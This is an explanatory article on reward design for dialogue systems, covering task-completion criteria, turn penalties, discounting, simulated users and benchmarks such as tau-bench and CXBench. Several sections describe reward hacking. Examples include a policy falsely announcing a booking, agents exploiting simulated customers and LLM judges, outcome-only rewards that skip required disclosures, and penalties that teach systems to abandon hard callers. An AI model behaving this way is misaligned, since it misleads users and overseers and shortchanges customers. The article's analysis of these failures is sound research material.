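# Reward design for dialogue systems: task completion, conversation length and user satisfaction

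## How a conversation becomes a learning problem

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in speech or text. Some systems handle task-oriented dialogue, which is conversation meant to get something specific done, such as booking a table or changing a flight. Others handle chit-chat, which is open-ended conversation with no task whose completion anyone could check. Since the late 1990s, researchers have trained dialogue systems by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward for how well things went, and shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Reward design is deciding how to compute that number, which is the only information the program receives in training about what the designer wants.

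In one conversation, a caller tells a booking line she would like an Italian restaurant on Friday. The system asks how many people are coming and at what time, and she says four, at seven. It asks which part of town, and she chooses the centre. It reads the details back, she confirms them, and it books a table and gives her the reservation number. In another conversation, a man tells a chat program that he has had an awful day. The program says it is sorry and asks what happened. He describes a presentation that went wrong and a manager who criticised him in front of the team. The program says this sounds humiliating and asks whether anyone spoke up for him. He writes that one colleague did, then says good night.

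Each conversation needs a numerical score. The booking should score well if the table exists and matches the request, and perhaps slightly less well if the call took too long. The chat has no comparable outcome to check. The man may have gone to bed comforted or given up on the program, and the transcript is consistent with both. Paek, in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, a position paper from Microsoft Research, doubted whether every dialogue can be treated as an optimisation problem with an objective that someone could write down. Early research mostly avoided this problem by working on bookings and enquiries.

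Recordings of good calls are not an adequate substitute for a numerical reward, as Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) explain in *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques*. Recordings can show which calls succeeded, but nobody can mark which action at a given moment was best for the call as a whole. A system that imitates the recordings learns the actions that past systems took most often. Reinforcement learning needs only a definition of success, which designers can usually provide for a booking.

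### States, actions and policies

At each turn the system is in some state, a summary of everything so far that bears on its next decision. A complete log of the call could serve as the state, but it is far too large to learn from, so designers compress it. For a booking, they usually build the state from slots, which are the pieces of information the task needs, in this case cuisine, day, party size, time and area. According to a survey by Schatzmann and colleagues, standard practice was to record only whether each slot is unknown, known or confirmed. Five slots with three possible statuses give 3⁵ = 243 states. The number grows quickly as descriptions become more detailed. One system in the survey had roughly 10⁸⁷ states, at a time when collections of annotated dialogues typically held about a thousand conversations.

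An action is whatever the system does next, such as asking for one slot or several, checking that it heard correctly, searching the database or ending the call. The dialogue policy is the rule the system uses to choose its next action, given the conversation so far. After the caller's first sentence, the system has the cuisine and day but not the other three slots. Under one policy, it would then ask for party size and time together. Under another it would ask for one thing at a time, and under a third it would first confirm that she said "Italian". *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2000) describes NJFun, a telephone system that told callers about things to do in New Jersey. NJFun learned only two kinds of decision, how open a question to ask and whether to confirm an answer. That still left 2⁴² possible policies, more than four trillion,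 while designers who write policies by hand and test them on callers can compare only a handful.

The state also leaves out what the caller wants, because the system has to infer that from her words, which it may mishear. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reports that speech recognisers got 15% to 30% of words wrong in places such as cars. A system that allows for this uncertainty keeps a belief state, which gives a probability to each thing the caller might want, and chooses its actions from those probabilities. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

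### Reward and return

After each action the system receives a reward, a number that may be positive, negative or zero. Task-oriented systems usually receive a small penalty for every turn and a large reward at the end for success. In a typical version from Young and colleagues, the system gains 20 points for a successful dialogue and loses one for each turn. The example below applies this scheme to the restaurant call, counting one system action plus the caller's reply as a turn.

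| Turn (t) | Slots before the action | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none known | ask an open question | −1 |
| 1 | cuisine and day known | ask for party size and time | −1 |
| 2 | all known except area | ask for area | −1 |
| 3 | all five known | read the details back | −1 |
| 4 | all five confirmed | book the table and report it | −1 + 20 = 19 |

The return is the total reward of the dialogue. With a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, each reward shrinks according to how late it arrives:

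R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

If γ is 1, later rewards are not discounted and the call has a return of 15. If γ is 0.9, the final 19 points count for 12.5, the earlier penalties add up to about 3.4, and the return is roughly 9. Both the penalty per turn and the discount favour shorter calls. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all the callers and mishearings the system may encounter.

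Designers choose these numbers largely by intuition. Frampton and Lemon's 2009 survey, *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, found that most of the work it covered based the reward on some mixture of task completion and length, with fairly ad hoc weights. Paek called the reward function perhaps the most hand-crafted part of the approach, and noted that a system's behaviour is very sensitive to it. NJFun used a simpler scheme, with a reward only at the end of the call and no discounting.

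How does a single number at the end teach the system what to do at the beginning? Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the return that the system can expect if it takes that action in that state and carries on well from there. After each action the system observes its reward r and the new state s′, and corrects the entry:

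Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The 20 points for a booking first raise the entry for "book" in the state where the caller has confirmed everything. On later calls, that higher entry raises the entry for reading the details back, and the increase continues to spread to earlier steps, towards the greeting. The system usually takes the action with the highest entry but sometimes takes a random one, because it cannot learn the value of an action it never tries.

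### Simulated users

This takes around 100,000 conversations for a realistic spoken system, Young and colleagues estimate, and few people would keep talking to a system that is still trying things at random. Researchers therefore train most systems with a user simulator, a program that plays the user. They first fit the simulator to recorded conversations, so that it predicts what a person would say in a given situation, and then let the dialogue system practise with it for as long as necessary.

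A simulator can be very simple. In *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000) treated dialogue design as an optimisation problem. Their simulated caller for a flight enquiry line was a short list of probabilities, which determined how many details she volunteered after the greeting, how often she answered the question asked or a different one, and whether she agreed to consider another airline. A fixed rule kept her goal constant, so that a caller bound for Pittsburgh did not switch to Philadelphia halfway through. Frampton and Lemon point out that Levin and colleagues could estimate only two of the six sets of probabilities from the available recordings and set the rest by intuition. Simulators have improved since, though they still tend to be easier to deal with than real people. Unlike a real caller's goal, a simulator's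 goal is set by the designer, who can therefore check afterwards whether the booking matches it.

### Language models as dialogue policies

Current systems are language models, and developers train them on the same principle, treating a whole conversation as one episode, the unit that earns a return. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up at Meta in which the state is the full conversation history, including any database searches and their results. The action is the next reply or search, and the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible continuation. A second language model plays the user, based on a description of the situation that the first model doesn't have access to, so the user's goal is as hidden as it was on the telephone. The task reward comes at the end of the conversation, when it meets a stopping condition or reaches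 a turn limit.

No table could hold an entry for every possible history, so a different learning step is needed. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, if success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, and two attempts out of eight end in a correct booking, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the words of the successful conversations more probable and those of the failures less so.

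Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained small language models this way on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions, with one reward between 0 and 1 per conversation. Their two-billion-parameter model completed 49.0% of tasks before training and 74.9% after. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the same model did not improve (41.2% before, 40.2% after), while a model twice its size rose from 46.7% to 53.9%.

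### Why errors in a reward are worse than errors in a metric

A metric is a number people use to judge a system, whereas a reward is a number that training maximises. One number can serve as both, and Paek considered it a strength of reinforcement learning that its objective can also be used to measure experimental results. Metrics and rewards are both proxies, measurable quantities used in place of what the designer cares about, and their errors do much more damage in a reward than in a metric.

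Suppose a program scores restaurant calls by searching the transcript for the words "your table is booked", without checking with the restaurant, and an ordinary system says those words falsely in two calls out of a hundred. Used as a metric, the program overstates the success rate by two percentage points, which is a minor problem. Used as a reward, it gives 20 points whenever the words appear. A policy that says them in its first turn earns a return of 19, while one that actually books the table in five turns earns 15. Because training only compares returns, once the system happens to make the false announcement, the rate of false announcements rises from 2% towards 100%, even though the scoring program has not changed.

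Researchers call this reward hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a formal version by Skalse and colleagues: a proxy is hackable if there are two policies for which the proxy scores the truly worse one higher. The definition is broad, and the paper notes that it does not settle whether the policy that training arrives at will be any good. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) observes that adding the same constant to every score does no harm, because the results are still ranked correctly. Errors cause trouble when they favour a particular behaviour. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds a less obvious case, in which the model already often produces a bad output and that output receives a middling reward. The reward is too low to make the output the best choice, but high enough for training to stall around it.

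The effect is easy to miss early in training, when a higher proxy reward usually does go with better quality, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports an experiment in which the two later diverged. It trained customer-service agents whose reward depended on whether the database ended up in the right state, a check that is hard to fool. One agent practised on a simulated customer with nearly deterministic phrasing, and another on a more varied one. The first earned higher rewards throughout training. However, when a different language model played the customer, the first agent's success on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply, and the second agent overtook it. The paper attributes this to the first agent having learned phrasings that drew helpful replies from its own simulated customer. Ordinary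 overfitting would produce much the same curves, but under either explanation the training reward no longer indicated how well the agent would do with other customers.

Models can exploit a reward more easily when the conversation has no checkable task. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to continue human conversations, with a small language model judging each continuation. The models learned to write overlong replies, reaffirm what the other person had just said, ask superfluous questions and repeat recent turns word for word. Adding a reward term based on length led to other tricks. All of these tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge that was not used in training. Scoring whole conversations instead of single replies does not solve the problem by itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) averaged a reward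 model's scores over simulated conversations and found that the policy exploited some of the same weaknesses, such as by putting several questions into one reply. A program trained with this sort of reward could easily ask the man with the awful day too many questions.

The usual precaution is to test the finished system on something it did not train on. Paek described testing a policy on the same simulated user that trained it as "essentially cheating", and Young and colleagues recommended using a different simulator for the test. A separate metric stays informative only while nobody optimises for it, and using it to choose between versions of a system is already a mild form of optimisation. Wahi cites a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate on one of an LLM judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had incorporated vocabulary that the judge scored highly,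 but the system was no more precise at its actual job of finding defects.

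## What counts as completing the task

A reward for task completion needs a rule for deciding whether the task was done, and reasonable rules can give different results for the same call. Suppose a caller wants a table for four at an Italian restaurant in the centre on Friday at seven. She also wants the reservation number and asks whether there is parking. The system takes down the cuisine, day, time and party size but never asks about the area. The first restaurant in its search results happens to be the only Italian place in the centre with a free table. The system books it without reading the details back, gives her the reservation number and ends the call without answering the question about parking.

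Designers can define task completion in several ways. Slot matching compares the values the system recorded with those in the caller's goal, and counts the call as complete only if all of them agree. A more lenient version gives credit for each correct slot. Designers can instead check whether the system gave the caller all the information she asked for. They can also ignore the conversation and check whether the restaurant's database ended up in the right state. Finally, they can write a checklist of yes-or-no items, and either reward each item met or give a reward only when every item is met.

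| Criterion | Relevant facts of the call | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every slot matched | area never filled in | 0 |
| Credit per slot | four slots of five correct | 0.8 |
| All requested information given | reservation number given, parking question unanswered | 0 |
| Correct final database state | one new booking, which fits the request | 1 |
| Checklist with credit per item | searched, booked a suitable table and gave the number, but did not read the details back or answer about parking | 0.6 |
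| Checklist with every item required | two items missed | 0 |

The system got the area right by luck, and the database criterion rewards it for that. Over many calls the luck averages out, because other callers will end up with a table in the wrong part of town. But the database criterion never penalizes the system for leaving the question unanswered, however many callers ask.

All of these criteria measure objective success, which means that someone compares the call or its effects with a known goal. (PARADISE, an evaluation framework from the 1990s, also uses a statistic called kappa to correct slot matches for chance agreement.) Researchers know the goal when they assign it to a test caller or write it into a simulator, but companies with real customers have to verify completion in other ways.

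### The NJFun experiment

The best-known early test of slot matching as a reward is *Empirical Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Spoken Dialogue System* (2000). Singh, Kearns and colleagues recruited 75 AT&T employees from outside the project to call NJFun, the telephone guide to New Jersey. NJFun had three slots to fill: the type of activity, the town and the time of day. Each participant received six tasks, described on web pages, such as finding a particular kind of attraction in a particular town.

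The first 54 participants called a training version that chose at random wherever the designers had left a decision open. The designers had allowed only options that would seem sensible to a caller. A few people skipped tasks, which left 311 dialogues. The researchers knew which task each call was for, so a program could compare the system's log with the task description. It scored a call +1 if all three slots held exactly the right values and −1 otherwise.

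The researchers then counted how often each action in each state had led to each next state. They used these counts to build a statistical model of how callers respond, and used the model to compute the policy with the highest expected reward. The other 21 participants held 124 dialogues with the system while it followed that fixed policy.

The researchers also calculated a second score, weak completion, which they did not use for training. It is −1 if any slot holds a wrong value, and otherwise the number of correct slots, from 0 to 3. NJFun treated an empty slot as "any", so a caller whose town slot was empty still heard the right places, but in a longer list. After each call, participants filled in a survey that supplied five subjective measures.

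| Measure | Range | Random choices | Learned policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary completion (the reward) | −1 to 1 | 0.048 | 0.274 | 0.059 |
| Weak completion | −1 to 3 | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Would use it again | 1 to 5 | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |
| Easy to use | 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| System understood me | 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| Knew what I could say | 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
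| Good, neutral or bad experience | −1 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |

The rise in the reward means that callers completed 63% of tasks instead of 52%. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good, and 0.059 is just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The test compared averages per person, so the sample is 21 people, not 124 calls. The p-value implies that the data are compatible with anything from no improvement to one of about 23 percentage points. The difference in weak completion had a p-value below the threshold, but weak completion is calculated from the same slots as the reward and was one of seven measures, so it adds only a little independent support.

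Random choice is also a weak baseline, so Singh and colleagues used the training calls to compare the learned policy with five standard ones. Some of these random calls happened to follow a given policy from beginning to end, and their average reward is an unbiased estimate of how a policy fixed in advance would have done. A policy that always asks open questions and always confirms the answers averaged 0.27 over eleven calls, and the other four standard policies averaged below zero. The learned policy averaged 0.67 over twelve calls, but the researchers had picked it using those same calls. Choosing the best of four trillion policies on the basis of 311 calls favours policies whose matching calls went well by chance. With the 21 new callers, the learned policy averaged 0.274, almost exactly the same as the best standard policy. The experiment is decent evidence that a system can learn from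 a completion reward with real people, but weak evidence that it learned a better policy than a good designer would have written.

More completed tasks brought no visible gain in satisfaction, and three of the five survey averages fell slightly. However, the study had too few test callers to establish that satisfaction stayed the same, because a moderate change in opinion would have gone unnoticed. For willingness to use the system again, the same calculation gives a range from a fall of about 0.65 points to a rise of about 0.35 on the five-point scale.

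The two completion scores can also teach different behaviour. Imagine a system that has two correct slots and could either ask for the third or leave it empty. Under weak completion, leaving it empty is worth 2. Asking is worth 3 if the system hears the answer correctly, with probability q, and −1 if it does not:

3q − (1 − q) > 2, so q > 0.75

The system should therefore ask only if its estimated chance of recognising the answer correctly is above 75%. Under binary completion, an empty slot guarantees a reward of −1, so asking is always at least as good as not asking. NJFun never chose whether to ask, since it learned only how to ask and whether to confirm. That may be why the researchers got nearly the same policy when they optimised for weak completion.

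### Scoring agents by the final state of a database

Besides filling slots, systems built on language models look up and change records by calling software functions, known as tools. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), created at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service AI, became a standard test of such agents. The agent has a set of tools and a policy document with the rules of the company it serves. As in the set-up at Meta, a language model plays the customer from instructions that the agent cannot see.

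In one retail task the customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. Under the shop's rules there is exactly one right outcome: the agent returns the bottle, refunds a particular credit card and changes nothing else. It must also mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64 at some point. The reward is a product:

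r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. The agent may look up anything and word its replies in any way. If the restaurant call had been a τ-bench task with parking among the required outputs, it would have scored 1 × 0 = 0. However, *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out that most tasks leave communication checks out of the main reward, so in practice the call might well have scored 1.

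A check like this is fast and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but it requires a lot of work beforehand. Each task must have a single correct outcome, so the customer's instruction must specify details such as which card to refund. Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation and removed ambiguities, and repeated this until they found none. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those that the agent rarely or never solved.

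They also introduced a measure of consistency, since a company needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, then

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This estimates the probability that k attempts all succeed. An agent with six successes in eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75%, but a pass^4 of only 15/70, or 21%. Programmers often use pass@k instead, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and here pass@4 would be 100%. That is reasonable for code, where tests can pick out the working version, but a customer gets only one attempt.

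In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, solved 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of solving each retail task on every attempt, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual figure was much higher, which implies that GPT-4o solved some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

### Results in late 2026

These early domains are now close to solved, and so is the first major addition, the telecom domain that Sierra released with τ²-bench in June 2025. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that both the customer and the agent can use tools in this domain, much as a support line talks someone through changing the settings on their own phone. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, lists a top score of 99.1% in its *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* ranking.

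The banking domain, added in τ³-bench in March 2026, is harder. The agent is not given the rules and has to find them among 698 documents. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a task draws on about 19 documents and takes nine or ten tool calls on average. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of tasks on the first attempt and 9.3% on all four attempts. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these tests to Southeast Asian languages, divides the all-attempts figure by the single-attempt figure to separate consistency from overall ability. For the best agent, this ratio rose from 0.36 with GPT-5.2 to 0.55 with GPT-5.5, so consistency improved along with overall ability.

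The leaders on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* have since reached about 51%, with Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3% and Grok 4.6 at 50.7%. The firm replaced the benchmark in its main index in September 2026, so newer models may be missing from the ranking. Retrieval is only part of the difficulty, since the best agent at the benchmark's launch solved only about 40% of tasks even when Sierra gave it the relevant documents. Voice agents also face the older problem of mishearing. The best one in Sierra's *τ-voice* completed 67% of tasks in April 2026, compared with about 85% for text. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports that calls often failed at the start because the agent misheard the name or email address needed to identify the customer.

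Errors in the benchmark caused some of the past failures. The same Sierra release corrected older tasks whose expected actions were wrong, and outside audits had already found many of these errors. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a new version of the banking test because the earlier grader had misjudged some conversations in which the agent ran into trouble and then recovered. Exact comparison also fails some agents that did nothing wrong. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) describes a benchmark of support tasks in which a correct decision fails if the agent records it with nonstandard field values. Such grading errors lower all agents' scores somewhat when the benchmark is used as a metric, but if it were used as a reward, they would train an agent to match the answer key even where the key is wrong or arbitrary.

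### Checklists and LLM judges

In many conversations, no database record shows whether the agent did what it should have, such as asking a clarifying question or suggesting a cheaper alternative. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the checkable outcome with a checklist. It uses GPT-5 to break each turn of recorded conversations between users and tool-using assistants into yes-or-no items. One item, from a conversation about financing a van, is whether the assistant proposed cheaper options once the payment had exceeded the user's $500 target, instead of going on to write a social media caption. The item includes a condition for passing, examples of failure, a weight of 0.2 and another item that the assistant must satisfy first.

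The weights within a turn add up to 1, and the reward is the average over the L turns of the conversation:

R = (1/L) Σₜ Σᵢ wₜᵢ sₜᵢ

where sₜᵢ is 1 if the agent met item i of turn t and 0 if it did not. In a two-turn conversation where the agent misses only the van item, the reward is (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9. A fairly small language model judges the items. Zhang and colleagues argue that it does so more reliably than it would give a mark for overall quality, because each item is a narrow question that comes with its own evidence. The same model also simulates the replies of some 5,000 tools whenever no recorded reply fits.

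A model trained on checklists could have learned only how to get high scores from the judge, so tests scored in other ways are more informative. On τ²-bench, which checks final outcomes, the trained model solved 26.8% of tasks, compared with 18.4% for a version that learned by imitating the same conversations. On ToolSandbox, another benchmark for tool use, the score rose from 55.3 to 68.2. The model still trailed an off-the-shelf model of the same size on τ²-bench (32.0%), which the paper attributes to training on much shorter conversations. Training that stronger model on 5,000 conversations closer to the test raised its score to 41.4%, while imitation raised it only to 32.8%.

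The checklist items describe what one assistant did in one recorded conversation, so an agent that solves the problem another way may fail some of them. The user's messages also come from the recording, so they stay the same whatever the agent says. If the agent fails an item that the next message depends on, the conversation has to stop. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding individual turns or steps. The agent learned faster at first, but training later collapsed, and a single reward for the whole conversation was more stable.

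Language models can also judge completion without a checklist. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on 2,620 problems, each of which starts with a vague request. In one, the user asks when the big game is, and the agent has to find out that he means the Los Angeles Lakers in October. The user then makes two follow-up requests, and an LLM judge decides separately whether the agent fully met each of the three. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 69.6% of requests but completed all three in only 39.8% of dialogues. If successes were independent, the second figure would be about 34% (0.696³), so successes tend to occur in the same dialogues. Both scores come from the same conversations, so the 30-point gap between them is entirely due to whether "the task" means one request or the whole dialogue.

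The researchers also had a judge rate the quality of each dialogue for correctness, consistency, relevance, efficiency and adaptability. GPT-5.4-mini received the highest overall rating but had the second-lowest success rate, at 56.3%. GLM-5.2 ranked second on success and seventh on quality. GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest tool calls and gave coherent answers, so it was rated highly for efficiency and consistency whether or not the user got what he wanted. In one dialogue it scored 0.925 for quality but failed all three requests. Across the nine models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.23. With only nine models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8, but the reversals for individual models are each based on thousands of dialogues.

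The success scores also come from a language model judge, so neither ranking measures performance directly. Human annotators agreed with the judge substantially on success (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) and moderately on quality (0.53). When scoring follow-up requests, the judge had no access to tool results from earlier requests, so it may have marked down agents that sensibly reused them. All nine models did worse on follow-ups, and Gholami and colleagues say they do not know how much of the decline is due to the judge missing those results.

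### Objections to completion as a reward

Test users do not always pursue the goal that researchers assign them. If an NJFun caller had misread the web page and asked about the wrong town, the system would have received a reward of −1 for doing exactly as she asked. Simulated users have similar problems. When Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed retail conversations, they traced four to typos or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instructions, which they then corrected. Mistakes of this kind mostly favour no particular behaviour, so they slow learning more than they misdirect it. Yao and colleagues defend simulating customers who are imperfect in other ways, such as a shopper who accepted the lamp the agent recommended without checking whether it had the features she wanted. They argue that real shoppers do this too, and that it is the agent's job to cope with them. Researchers can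 also ask callers whether they got what they wanted, though the answers contain errors too.

Another objection is that a yes-or-no score treats all successes as equal, and all failures too. A table at a quiet restaurant may suit the caller better than one next to the kitchen, and a booking for the wrong time is less bad than one in the wrong city. *A Matter of TASTE* acknowledges that a single check on the final state overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction, but uses one for simplicity and comparability. Where one solution is clearly best, designers can write the preference into the goal, as in the water bottle task, where the customer wants whichever option saves her more. To distinguish between failures, they can give partial credit. AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows that Artificial Analysis runs, scores the share of objectives that an agent completes, but gives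 zero if the agent breaks any of the task's restrictions. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% and met every objective in 41.6% of workflows. Partial credit gives a learning system something to improve on while full success is still rare. However, someone has to decide how much each part counts, and completing only some of the parts can leave a customer worse off, as when an agent cancels her old flight without booking the new one.

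The most damaging evidence concerns conduct that the final state doesn't record. An agent may process a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the shop's rules but produces the right database, so Yao and colleagues describe a reward of 1 as necessary but perhaps not sufficient for a successful conversation. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such violations happen, using 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking, insurance and healthcare, and scoring outcome and procedure separately. In one task, a customer disputes a payment with a bank that requires written confirmation of the complaint. US rules oblige the bank to tell him so and to give him the address. Two agents can file identical disputes even if only one of them tells him this.

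In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, 69.3% of 840 conversations across seven models reached the right outcome, but only 13.8% also followed the required procedure. About four in five of the conversations that reached the right outcome therefore included at least one violation. The scoring is strict, since a single violation of any severity fails the conversation. A more lenient standard would narrow the gap, but it would have to be far more lenient to close it. An LLM judge decides the points that depend on wording, and Yu and colleagues note that failing the test does not establish that anyone broke the law.

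A reward based only on the final state is the same for both bank agents, so it does not train an agent to inform the customer. If the reward also includes a penalty per turn, and informing the customer takes an extra turn, training reinforces leaving that turn out.

Final-state scoring does penalise some misconduct. Sierra found that many models take the right actions and then add others that nobody requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needs a new card. The extra dispute makes the final state wrong. But final-state scoring misses an agent that reads out someone else's account details, because this changes nothing in the database. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents in banking, recommends checking the final state and the record of the conversation together. CXBench does this with 53 rules. A program checks the rules about the order of events or the use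 of tools, and the LLM judge checks the rest, such as a ban on misleading promises.

Designers can also make some violations impossible, so the reward does not have to discourage them. In CXBench's default mode, the agent can only draft a dispute, and the software files it once the customer confirms the details. This guarantees confirmation before filing, but disclosures and promises still depend on what the agent says.

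## Penalising long dialogues: turn penalties and the discount factor

A reward for completion alone gives a booking that takes fifty turns the same score as one that takes five. Most callers would prefer the shorter call, so designers subtract a penalty for every turn, discount the final reward by a factor γ per turn, or do both. The two methods affect calls that are going badly in different ways.

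Suppose that success is worth 20 and failure 0, that the system has a chance p of success, and that n more turns will pass before the outcome. The expected return from this point on is:

- with a turn penalty of 1: 20p − n
- with a discount factor only: 20p × γⁿ

The turn penalty subtracts one point per turn regardless of the call's expected reward, whereas discounting subtracts a fixed share of that reward. With γ = 0.95 and a reward of 20 points for success, each extra turn subtracts 5%, which is one point if success is certain but only 0.4 points if the chance of success is 40%.

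The discount factor can also represent the chance that a caller stays on the line. Paek notes that it suits any process that may stop at each step with probability 1 − γ, such as a call in which the user may hang up. If 5% of the remaining callers hang up at every turn, 77% are still on the line after five turns and 36% after twenty, and discounting at 0.95 multiplies the rewards at those turns by the same fractions. A designer could therefore estimate γ from call records. At 0.95, half the callers would be gone after about 14 turns, and at 0.99 after about 69. However, a single constant cannot represent callers who hang up mainly when the system has misheard them twice. And if the simulated callers already hang up during training, discounting at the same rate counts the hang-ups twice.

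### Whether to ask one more question

Imagine that the restaurant system has all five details and could either book at once or read them back first. Reading them back takes one turn and raises the chance of a correct booking from p to p′. With success worth 20, failure 0 and a penalty of 1, it is worth asking if

20p′ − 1 > 20p, so p′ − p > 0.05

With a penalty of 1 per turn and a gap of 20 between the rewards for success and failure, an extra question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. This threshold depends on the size of the penalty relative to the gap. In *Composite Task-Completion Dialogue Policy Learning via Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2017) kept the penalty at 1 but gave 120 for success and −60 for failure. That gap is 180, so a rise of 0.56 percentage points is enough.

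Under discounting alone, with failure worth 0, the system should ask if γp′ > p, so the chance of success after the question must exceed p/γ. The size of the success reward cancels out. The table shows how high this chance must be for asking to be worthwhile.

| Scheme | Chance now 0.40 | Chance now 0.80 | Chance now 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success 20, failure 0, penalty 1 | 0.450 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
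| Success 120, failure −60, penalty 1 | 0.406 | 0.806 | 0.956 |
| γ = 0.95, no penalty | 0.421 | 0.842 | 1.000 |
| γ = 0.99, no penalty | 0.404 | 0.808 | 0.960 |

Under both the turn penalty and discounting, a system that is already 95% sure of success never asks another question, because the question would have to raise its chance above 100% to be worthwhile. The two schemes differ most when the chance of success is low. At 40%, the penalty requires a gain of 5 percentage points, but discounting requires only 2.1.

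### Giving up

A turn penalty can make it optimal to abandon the caller. If success earns 20, each turn loses 1 and failure carries no further penalty, ending the call now returns 0 and continuing returns 20p − n on average, where p is the chance of success and n is the expected number of remaining turns. The system should therefore give up whenever 20p is less than n. For example, a caller on a noisy line might have a 40% chance of getting a table after ten more turns. Continuing is worth 8 − 10 = −2, so the system does better by hanging up. Callers whom the speech recogniser often mishears tend to need more turns and succeed less often, so such a system would drop them first.

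With Peng and colleagues' numbers, giving up is better only when 180p is less than n, so the system would continue with this caller. With discounting and a reward of 0 for failure, continuing always has a positive expected return, so giving up is never better. Stopping early is sometimes right, for instance if the system can transfer the caller to a person. But the designer then has to give the transfer its own reward, because otherwise it earns the same as hanging up.

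A system may also learn to give up even when another policy would earn more reward. Peng and colleagues trained a travel-planning system on simulated users, in dialogues of up to 60 turns. At the start of training, such a system almost never succeeds, so it loses 60 points plus one per turn in nearly every dialogue, and the shortest dialogues score best. The researchers observed that it could easily learn a policy that "failed fast" by ending the dialogue immediately, which returns about −61. A policy that succeeds half the time and takes 30 turns returns 0, but the system had too few successes to learn such a policy. Peng and colleagues therefore started it off with 100 dialogues from a hand-written system, and kept them as training examples until it succeeded about as often as the hand-written one.

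Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019), in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, object to turn penalties because they may lead the system to end a session too quickly to do the task properly. In their example, a user asks for a cheap five-star hotel and none exists. The fastest response is to book a three-star hotel without checking with the user. If the system checks, it learns that the user prefers a four-star hotel, even at a higher price, and needs parking.

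They also compared several systems on tasks that could combine hotel, restaurant and other bookings. Three learned from a hand-set reward of 80 for success, −40 for failure and −1 per turn. A fourth, the researchers' own, inferred a reward for every turn from recorded human dialogues. The last column of the table shows the hand-set reward calculated from each system's average results.

| System | Reward in training | Turns | Success | Return under the hand-set reward |
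|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP-MBCM | hand-set | 2.99 | 28.9% | −8 |
| ACER | hand-set | 10.49 | 50.8% | 10 |
| PPO | hand-set | 9.83 | 59.1% | 21 |
| GDPL | inferred from human dialogues | 7.64 | 86.5% | 56 |

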